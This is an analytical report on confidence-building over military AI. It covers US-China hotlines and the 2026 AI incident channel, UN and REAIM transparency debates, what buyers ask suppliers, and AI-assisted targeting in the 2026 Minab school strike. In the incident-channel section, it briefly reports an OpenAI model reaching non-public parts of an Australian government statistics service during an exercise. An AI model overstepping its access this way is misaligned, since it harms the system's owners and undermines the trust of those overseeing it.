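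Annex II is harder to use for military AI, partly because of American law. In 1999 Congress barred the Pentagon from exchanges that would create a security risk by exposing the Chinese armed forces to certain activities. These include advanced combined-arms operations and experiments in new ways of fighting. The law should allow a briefing on a published directive, but Pentagon lawyers would probably object if the Navy invited Chinese officers to watch a drone swarm find its own targets.

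The two sides could write a third annex for autonomous systems. Under it, each navy might state, before sending armed drones into named waters, whether their software could attack a target that no operator had selected. This would give the captain in the strait a direct answer, though nobody could check it. The two ministries have added to the 2014 texts before, agreeing the annex on encounters between aircraft in 2015, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. But that annex mostly restated good airmanship. An annex on autonomy would require each side to disclose information that it now gives no one, so its chances may be closer to those of the failed proposals on missiles and Taiwan.

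### Hotlines and the break of 2022

The two forces have three older channels besides the memorandums. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, naval and air officers meet to discuss safety. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks cover broader questions. The defence telephone link, set up in 2008, lets senior officials make urgent calls.

The telephone link has worked at least once when it mattered. In the autumn of 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to create a crisis with China before the election, according to War on the Rocks. But Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried the link, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

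In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded on 5 August by cancelling the policy talks, the maritime safety meetings and talks between regional commanders. It did not withdraw from the notification memorandum, but the yearly review of notices was supposed to take place just before the policy talks, so cancelling those talks left the review without a scheduled date.

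The break lasted more than a year. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined the call, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). That spring Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said he had asked every month for a year and a half to speak to Chinese commanders and had received no reply, according to Semafor's *Beijing and DC's military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying*. Civilian contacts recovered sooner. By the summer of 2023, two cabinet secretaries and the American climate envoy had visited China while military talks were still stalled, according to George Washington University's national security media site.

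President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to restore the military talks when they met in California in November 2023. The policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime meetings in April. A year after the California meeting, China's defence minister refused to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, and Chinese officials blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. According to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, this was the first breakdown in the talks in a year.

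### AI joins the agenda in 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. Neither side announced an agreement or a date for another meeting.

The two sides' accounts show that they came to discuss different things. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, meaning mainly the controls on advanced chips. This difference persisted in 2026. Washington treats the dangers of AI as a separate subject, while Beijing sees little reason to discuss them without also discussing its access to chips.

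On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest statement on military AI that the two countries have made together.

The statement required no change in US policy, because the United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop". It was more informative about China, which had not previously said this publicly with the United States. But it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still let AI interpret radar data and warn the president of incoming missiles. A human would then have a few minutes to decide how to respond, and perhaps no independent way to check the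 warning. The statement also gave neither government a way to verify the other's compliance.

Chinese defence officials turned down a meeting between their minister and Austin within days of the Lima summit. Xi had just agreed there to a principle on nuclear weapons that Austin would have to help carry out.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and were due to meet again in Miami in December. The May summit was mainly about trade. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the May and September meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, but most of the public detail dates from September.

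On 20 September, days before Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at a bank's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him describing this as moving "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said chip controls were excluded. The Chinese side did not say whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented the exchanges as part of consultations on trade and the economy.

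China accepted within the week. By 26 September both governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese government continued to write "AI".

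| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| **New York, 20–21 September 2026** | Proposed alerts about AI incidents | Constructive talks that included AI; no mention of alerts |
| **Washington, 23–25 September 2026** | "Super intelligence" dialogue, next exchange "by November"; channel for incidents | "AI" dialogue, next exchange "in November"; channel for incidents; military memorandum "as soon as possible" |
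| **Crisis working group, 2–3 November 2026** | Practical measures and additional channels | Carrying out what the presidents had agreed |
| **Shenzhen, 19 November 2026** | Humans involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent | Managing differences, preventing escalation, drawing up an action plan |

The choice of name could affect which incidents the channel covers. Bessent later described it as a channel for serious incidents involving either country's "SI" models, which suggests the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI build. A drone's ship-recognition program is artificial intelligence by any ordinary definition, but few people would call it superintelligent. If the channel opened, an American official could reasonably think that a faulty Chinese drone was outside its scope while a Chinese official thought it was covered.

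In China's account of the September summit, the two armed forces would also sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) reported that the two sides had been discussing better channels before the visit. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments are speeding up work on military crisis communications, but attributes the promise to sign to China's foreign ministry, whose one-page statement was "light on details".

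Beijing remained positive about the AI talks, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went further than either government's statement, and China's public summary listed neither subject.

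An exchange on testing would be a first step, since rivals can share test methods without revealing where a particular system fails. But Bessent was talking about models that companies are about to release. Navies do not release their targeting software, so Chinese and American officials could discuss chatbot testing for years without discussing how to test weapons.

### What Bessent said about humans and military decisions

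Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
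- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The three versions would have different effects on a drone over the strait. Under the first, a human would have to be involved in every decision to fire. The second would allow the drone to fire by itself unless the action was "major", and sinking one patrol boat might not count as major. Under the third, an admiral could approve an operation on Monday and leave hundreds of drones to choose their own targets until Friday.

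The third version would change almost nothing. The US directive already calls for a commander to use judgement before launching an autonomous weapon, and China's 2022 paper describes acceptable weapons as always under human control. Neither government is likely to want software to start a war without human approval. The first version would be a real restriction. It would also be surprising, because earlier in the year the US administration had refused to let a supplier rule out fully autonomous weapons. The last two versions are more likely readings, because both include the word "major" and Bessent repeated the idea.

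No Chinese account has confirmed any of the three. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting Xi called for managing differences and preventing escalation, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan, but it does not mention military AI. Xi may well have agreed with Trump in person, but a treasury secretary's recollection on television is much weaker evidence than the Lima statement, which both governments published. It leaves no text for a Chinese officer to follow, or for an American officer to cite if a Chinese drone fired on its own.

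### What existed by early December 2026

The memorandum on military crisis communication had apparently not been signed. According to Tserkovny (2026), *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, a Russian magazine's summary of South China Morning Post reporting, in mid-November the two sides were still trying to finish it before the Shenzhen summit, and disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks. No announcement came at the summit or afterwards. If that report is right, Washington was causing the delay this time, after years of American complaints that Beijing would not talk.

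There was also no public sign that the AI dialogue had met separately in November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have met without publicity, or the White House may count the Shenzhen summit as the promised "exchange", since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

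The two governments had agreed to create the incident channel but had not shown that it worked. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Its article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A case from June 2026 shows that the risk is real. During an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry during a crisis, the ministry's defenders would have little reason to assume it was an accident.

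Neither armed force is publicly known to take part in the AI dialogue or the channel. Bessent has spoken for the American side, and treasury and trade officials first discussed the channel in New York. China has often suspended military contacts, so a channel run by economic officials might survive the next dispute over Taiwan. But if an incident involved a weapon, those officials would have to find someone in their own defence ministry who knew what the weapon was doing.

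Meanwhile, the military channels were busier than they had been for years. The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei. The group discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). On 13 November, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the meeting, and its spokesperson emphasised the need to deliver on what the presidents had agreed, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither account mentions AI or how close the memorandum was.

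Naval and air officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the 1998 maritime agreement. Global Times reported that they reviewed how both sides had followed the rules of behaviour over the year and chose topics for 2027. China went ahead with the meeting even though the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on AI chips two days before it began. Beijing evidently does not break off military talks over every grievance, and its refusals in August 2022 and November 2024 were both about Taiwan.

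### A faulty drone at two in the morning

A Chinese navy drone over the strait could develop a software fault, lose its radio link and start treating an American frigate as a target. If the officers operating it noticed, they could not recall the drone, but they would want to tell the Americans that nobody had ordered an attack.

They could try the defence telephone link, but the drone could reach the frigate in minutes, and the link connects ministers and generals. The duty officer would have to wake a superior, who would probably need political approval before speaking to the Pentagon. The AI incident channel might not cover drones, and if treasury officials answered it, they would have to pass the message on. The planned memorandum might create a faster channel, but it would have to be signed first.

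The quickest way to warn the captain would be by radio from a nearby Chinese ship or aircraft. Officers have rules for such conversations, but the rules were written for crews. Under the 2015 annex on air encounters, for example, aircrew should avoid rude language and gestures, which is irrelevant to drones. The older international collision regulations contain a better model. A ship that cannot manoeuvre as it should shows two red lights, one above the other, to warn that it is "not under command". The two navies could agree on an equivalent radio message for drones, which would identify the craft, report that it was malfunctioning and tell the captain which way to turn.

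The officers who meet under the maritime agreement could work out how to warn a ship about a malfunctioning drone without revealing how any drone chooses its targets. The ship's captain would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a navy could send a drone at a frigate to see how it reacts and then claim a fault. But even a captain who doubts the warning can turn away and prepare to fire, so listening to it does not put the ship at a disadvantage.

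### Why Beijing cuts contacts and Washington wants them open

American officials see military contact as most useful when relations are worst. An official testified that the Pentagon asked for a call after it shot down the balloon because it wanted "no misunderstanding or miscalculation in Beijing" about what it had done, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows 'Concerning Lack of Interest' in Talks, DOD Says*. On this view, anger at the other side is no reason to cut off a hotline. American planners also have a practical interest in contact, since their ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast and are likely to be involved in any accident there.

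Chinese leaders have several reasons to see hotlines differently. Their system relies on slow collective decisions and does not let a general improvise in a call with an American, the Associated Press explained in a story carried by Setopati. They also suspect that Americans use hotlines to talk their way out of trouble they have caused. In *A Crisis in Communication*, a paper from the Singapore institute RSIS, Chen (2023) adds that picking up the phone might look like giving in too early, especially if Beijing thinks Washington started the crisis.

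The most important objection to safety measures is that they may encourage the behaviour China wants to stop. Michael Green, who advised two American presidents on Asia, says the Chinese are wary of steps that might normalise what they see as provocation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. If a phone call could settle an accident near Hainan, the United States would have less reason to keep its patrols away. Withholding the call makes the patrols riskier and also punishes Washington. The Standard reported that Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for the region, accused China of opening and closing channels to show whether it was pleased. Chinese officials might accept that description and see nothing wrong with the practice.

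A hypothetical example illustrates when this strategy would make China safer. Suppose American patrol flights create a 10% chance of a collision each year. If one collision in 50 leads to fighting when the hotline works, the yearly risk of fighting is 0.2%. If one in five leads to fighting without the hotline, the risk is 2%. For China to be no worse off after closing the hotline, the yearly chance of a collision would have to fall from 10% to 1%. If that chance is proportional to the number of patrol flights, the United States would have to cut them by about 90%.

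Nothing like that happened after 2022. American patrols continued, and the Pentagon counted more risky encounters. The cut-off may have helped Beijing in other ways, for example by making American politicians think harder about visiting Taiwan, but it seems to have failed to keep American forces at a distance. Drones are likely to make it even less effective at this, because an admiral has much less reason to keep an aircraft away from a hostile coast when it has no crew who could be killed or captured.

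China may also need the hotline itself if its own software fails and it wants to prevent an American response. In that case, it would have less reason to fear looking weak. The 2020 call suggests that Chinese officers will listen when an American offers reassurance without asking for anything. Chen recommends saving the hotline for true emergencies and building trust first, but building trust first is hard because the two sides most need the hotline when trust is low.

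Like China, the United States uses military contact as a reward and a punishment. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, the large naval exercise it leads in the Pacific, to protest against Chinese military construction in the South China Sea. American sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister in March 2023, gave Beijing a reason to refuse a meeting with Austin that June. Washington has generally tried to keep emergency calls out of this bargaining.

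### The lapsed talks with Russia

American policy towards Russia followed the same pattern. In June 2021 Biden and President Vladimir Putin started a "strategic stability dialogue" on nuclear weapons and other technologies that could upset the balance between their countries. Officials met in Geneva in July and September and set up two working groups. One of these, on capabilities with strategic effects, could have discussed military AI. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but within days the Pentagon opened a telephone line to the Russian defence ministry to prevent accidental clashes between the two forces near Ukraine.

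The dialogue has not resumed in that form. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration committing them to maintain strategic stability, according to Global Times. At the meeting, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms and for keeping channels open "at all levels", which is close to what American officials asked of China in 2022. The three leaders announced no working group on military AI.

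## Voluntary exchange through the United Nations and military AI summits

Most governments have no telephone link to the Pentagon or yearly meeting with Chinese officers, so they mostly rely on the United Nations and a series of summits on responsible military AI to learn about other countries' military AI or to press powerful states to disclose more. Diplomats there often advocate sharing information, but they have not obliged any state to do so.

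### What the General Assembly asked for

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The request therefore covered decision-support software, which the Pentagon's directive leaves out.

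The Secretary-General published the replies in June 2025, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). They come from the European Union and 31 states, including China, Russia, India and Israel but not the United States.

Because the Assembly had asked for opinions, governments could answer at length without disclosing anything about their own forces. A few gave some details anyway. France named Oreille d'or, an acoustic-analysis system that helps operators focus on the signals worth their attention. Japan listed its defence ministry's seven priority uses of AI, starting with detecting and identifying targets. Israel set out principles for responsible use but named no system, though journalists had already reported on its targeting software.

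In the report's conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged states to develop regional transparency measures. Southeast Asian defence ministers had already agreed in February 2025 to exchange information on AI's implications for the defence sector. Guterres also recommended that the Assembly take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which set up a single three-day meeting. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) said the meeting would be open to all states, academics, companies and campaigners, and that UNODA would write a factual summary of it for the Assembly's disarmament committee. The vote was 167 to 5, with five abstentions, according to a United Nations record. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China neither opposed the resolution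 nor abstained.

The United States and Israel had both voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's explanation that the new text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. A three-day meeting would have required little of the United States, so it presumably objected to what might follow.

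The informal exchanges on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to the agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the opening session was meant to give participants a shared baseline. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts described tools such as Maven, the software that helped American forces identify targets in Iran that year. The United States did not attend, so no American delegation could answer questions about Maven.

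Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but did not agree on any. Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures. Participants largely agreed to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador asked states to think about next steps for the Assembly's autumn session. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the meeting could lead to a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

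### Three views of transparency

In the 2025 replies, Pakistan called for regular reporting. Others supported only voluntary exchange, and a few expressed suspicion of outside scrutiny. The table quotes Pakistan and examples of the other two views.

| View | State | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular reporting** | Pakistan | A catalogue "based on voluntary information shared by the Member States" |
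| **Voluntary exchange** | Norway | "development and publication of national strategies and policy documents" |
| | Chile | "information exchange and consultations among States on good practices" |
| | Britain | "transparency mechanisms to reduce the risk of misinterpretation" |
| | Indonesia | "sharing AI capabilities in the military domain, where appropriate" |
| | China | "dialogue and exchange to enhance mutual understanding" |
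| **Suspicion of scrutiny** | Egypt | No "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" |
| | Iran | No "politically motivated, discriminatory or conditional approach" |

Under Pakistan's voluntary scheme, the Secretary-General would regularly assess military AI capabilities and their risks, using information that states chose to supply. Pakistan also raised the possibility of a UN register of military AI, but preferred to use existing forums for now. Such a register would probably have the same gaps as the UN Register of Conventional Arms, since states could omit what they wanted to hide.

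India wanted any regulation of military AI to "respect national jurisdiction and competence". It told the UN that it was developing a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, but it did not offer to share the results. Pakistan has a particular reason to want this information. It warned that AI surveillance might make a government overconfident that it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Pakistan did not name a government, but India is the obvious candidate.

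Among the supporters of voluntary exchange, Indonesia made the broadest proposal. Norway and Chile wanted states to share policies and lessons, but a ship's captain in a strait could not use these to learn whether a particular drone had a pilot. Indonesia's proposal covered capabilities, which could include that information, but the words "where appropriate" would let the drone's owner decide whether to share it. China offered dialogue and supported a system for testing and assessing military AI, but did not specify any information it would share.

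Egypt and Iran did not reject information exchange as such. Egypt wanted states to share knowledge and best practices, and humans to be able to review the algorithms in military systems, but it was concerned that oversight and export controls could stop states from acquiring technology. Iran objected to the term "responsible application", which it considered so abstract that governments could use it for political ends, and proposed "peaceful application" instead.

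The worry about unequal treatment deserves a better answer than it usually gets, because the same disclosure rule can harm a weaker navy more. If every navy had to publish how its drones fail, a navy with six drones of one type would reveal the weaknesses of its whole drone fleet, while a navy with thousands of drones of thirty types could publish the failures of one type and lose little. Requiring only methods and policies to be published avoids most of this problem, although a small defence ministry may still lack the staff to document them.

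### The talks on autonomous weapons

Russia wants states to discuss military AI mainly in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there need consensus, so Russia can block any it opposes. It called the summits on responsible military AI divisive because their organisers had left out the views of many states.

Russia accepts some exchange of information within the talks. In 2019 the participants agreed on 11 guiding principles, and Russia told the UN that its law takes full account of them. It described exchanging information on how each country applies the principles as "a way of building confidence and enhancing transparency". But it dismissed concepts such as reliability, traceability and explainability, which a worried neighbour would most want to ask about, as generally having no legal bearing.

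Russia's reply shows why such an exchange could still be useful. Russia listed several ways to control an AI weapon, including limits on its targets and on where and when it operates. It also wanted "a human operator or an upper-level control system" to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. An upper-level control system could be another piece of software, so a foreign officer would want to know whether Russia considers a weapon to be under human control when only another machine can stop it.

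The talks have produced principles more readily than detailed rules, and Pakistan called their progress slow. The participants' mandate was to work out elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026, after which formal negotiations could begin. Much of the practical exchange on weapons reviews has taken place at separate meetings of like-minded states.

The General Assembly has also taken up autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how discussions expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. The Assembly adopted a separate resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on the same day as resolution 80/58, affirming that international law applies to these weapons. A forum in New York includes states that have not joined the convention, but Russia opposes moving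 the subject to other forums.

### The Political Declaration and the A Coruña summit

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, which is not legally binding. Lithuania and Italy, which both support the declaration, say it covers legal reviews, rigorous testing, oversight and clearly defined uses for each system.

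States that endorse the declaration also share information with each other. Austria and Germany lead its working group on oversight and, by Austria's account, have helped governments there share best practices and ways of writing policy. Israel, which endorsed the declaration more recently, told the UN that states should continue to discuss how they deploy and use military AI. These exchanges may improve members' policies, but a government outside the group learns little from them unless a member publishes what it has shared.

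The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are open to a wider range of participants, including companies and researchers. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, the Netherlands and 57 other countries agreed on a call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". According to Italy, it called for effective legal reviews and for trust- and confidence-building measures.

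The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, was meant to put such principles into practice. Its document, "Pathways to Action", included a commitment to be transparent about how armed forces make decisions when they use AI in conflicts, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). This commitment is more relevant to decision-support software than a promise to publish a strategy would be, because an armed force that honoured it would have to explain what its officers do with a list of proposed targets.

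Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states at the summit signed. The United States and China declined. The United States had supported earlier summit documents, so its refusal was a reversal, like the change in its UN vote two months before. China had told the UN that it wanted governance frameworks "based on universal participation and broad consensus", and a summit of 80 states falls short of that. This may partly explain China's reluctance, but it would also be a convenient reason to avoid a commitment it did not want.

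Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". He meant that each would be better off if all showed restraint but fears being the only one to do so. The same reasoning can apply to disclosure. Suppose two navies can each publish a table showing when their drones fail. Each navy gains 3 points by reading the other's table and loses 2 by publishing its own.

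| One navy's result | The other publishes | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **It publishes** | 1 | −2 |
| **It withholds** | 3 | 0 |

Each navy scores 2 points more by withholding its table, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and score 0, although each would score 1 if both published.

The result changes if the two navies exchange tables every year and each stops when the other does. A navy that withholds its table gains 2 points once, then loses the 1 point a year that the exchange would have brought. It does better to continue if it expects the exchange to last more than two further years. This is an argument for regular reports like those Pakistan proposed, rather than declarations at occasional summits. But it assumes that each navy can tell whether the other's table is true. Without verification, a navy could publish a false one every year.

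The dilemma also disappears if disclosure does almost no harm, as with test methods or an outline of legal reviews. Although fear of helping an enemy is a good reason to withhold a table of a system's failures, it doesn't justify refusing to explain who approves a target nearly as well.

### What buyers want suppliers to disclose

Most countries will buy or license military AI from others, and their first difficulty is finding out what they have acquired. Afina reports that participants at the five regional consultations UNIDIR facilitated in 2025 worried about depending on foreign technology that did not suit local needs and about lacking the expertise to buy it responsibly. They also wanted neutral, independent channels for dealing with other states and industry.

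Wealthier states share some of these worries. Norway, a NATO member with its own military AI strategy, told the UN that relying on commercial systems could mean losing control over updates. Indonesia said companies should be responsible for monitoring the risks of their products and telling others about them.

*Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026), a paper based on remarks at the Geneva meeting, lists in more detail what buyers should investigate. The list is easy to apply to the country on the strait that imported six armed drones.

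| What the buyer should ask | Why it matters for the drones |
|---|---|
| Which country's laws bind the supplier? | Its government might order it to stop supporting the drones in a crisis |
| Who can update the software remotely? | An update could change how the drones choose targets |
| What data can the supplier see? | Video from patrols could show where the navy is looking |
| Which cloud services and subcontractors are involved? | The drones might stop working if another company withdrew |
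| Can the buyer audit the system? | Without records, investigators may be unable to explain an attack |
| How can the buyer end the contract? | It may be unable to switch suppliers or operate the drones alone |

None of these questions requires the supplier to explain its algorithms. Argüello also recommends model contract clauses, records of every software change and checklists for assessing suppliers. These tools would be especially useful to small defence ministries, which have little bargaining power. Even the Pentagon had a public dispute with an AI supplier over permitted uses in 2026, and a country buying six drones lacks the Pentagon's power to exclude a company from the world's largest defence market.

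Buyers also have good reason to ask for test results broken down by weather and type of target. A supplier might reasonably hesitate, because it may sell the same drone to countries on both sides of the strait. A table of the drone's failures would also show one navy when its rival's drones were easiest to fool. The supplier could let the buyer run its own trials instead, but thorough trials would reveal much the same thing.

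Suppliers' disclosures also limit what buyers can tell their neighbours. Argüello proposes that states name contact points and voluntarily report serious incidents, without revealing sensitive capabilities, so that others can distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. But if one of the six drones attacked a trawler and only the manufacturer had the records, the buyer's government could not say whether the attack was deliberate. It would need access to those records within hours and permission to share the relevant part with the trawler's government. The buyer could get both much more easily before signing the contract than after the attack.

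## What states refuse to share: AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Almost all the evidence points to an American missile, and American forces were using AI software called Maven to help choose their targets. The Pentagon could consult its own records to find out what went wrong, whereas a small navy with imported drones might have to ask the manufacturer. Nine months later, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

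### What is known about Maven and Minab

The name Maven refers to both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is a set of computer-vision programs that search satellite images, video and radar for possible targets. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines their results with other intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. It is a decision-support system, so Directive 3000.09 does not require senior officials to review it.

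American officials have confirmed the outline of how they used Maven. They said it helped them identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said in March that AI let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

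Outsiders have also established much about the strike on the school. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit it and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead go as high as about 175. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined 14 videos and photographs from the scene and about 40 satellite images taken over 25 years. Such evidence can show what the missiles hit, but not why they were aimed there.

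The explanations come from unnamed officials, through the press. The school and a Revolutionary Guard base once shared a compound, but a fence separated them by 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In 2019 an American analyst reportedly noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. A July letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), repeats this account and cites reports that staff ignored warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, sources said that Maven recommended the site as a target and that some Centcom staff trusted its recommendations too much.

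President Trump has disputed American responsibility. "I don't think it was us," he said in the summer, adding that he had not read the Pentagon's report (Associated Press, 2026). In March he suggested that Iran might have its own Tomahawk missiles, but no American official has offered evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Meanwhile, an American official told reporters that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

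Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. This could be true even if Bloomberg's sources are right, because software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong database entry. Anthropic's Claude model reportedly ran within Maven at the time. Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

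Investigators reportedly submitted their report in April. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings had still not been released.

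### What an outside government still cannot find out

A Chinese officer has practical reasons to study the Minab strike. If an American missile hit a Chinese radar station during a crisis, Beijing would need to judge within hours whether Washington meant to hit it. The officer would want to know how Maven's recommendations become strikes and how often they are wrong. The table lists questions about the Iran war that public evidence does not answer, with the kind of information each answer would contain.

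| Unanswered question | Kind of information | Usual reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes? | Performance data | An enemy could exploit the weaknesses |
| Which examples taught the software to recognise a military site? | Training data | They would expose intelligence sources and gaps |
| How recent did the intelligence on a target have to be? | Rules of engagement | An enemy could shelter behind the limits |
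| Who approved the strike, after how long, and did anyone skip a check? | Approvals and waivers | Officials need to deliberate in private |
| Which warnings did the approving officer see? | Failure investigations | The inquiry is unfinished, or its methods are secret |
| What did Claude do, and what could Anthropic see or refuse? | Supplier terms | Contracts are commercially confidential |

The published figure for Project Maven's speed does not show how long people spent checking each target in Iran. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, a former director of the agency that runs Maven, said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000 people who chose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people checked 1,000 proposals an hour, each would have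 72 seconds per proposal. But the Pentagon has not said how many people checked targets in Iran, and they had weeks to prepare for the first day, so the officer in Beijing could not tell whether someone studied the school's entry for an hour or a few seconds.

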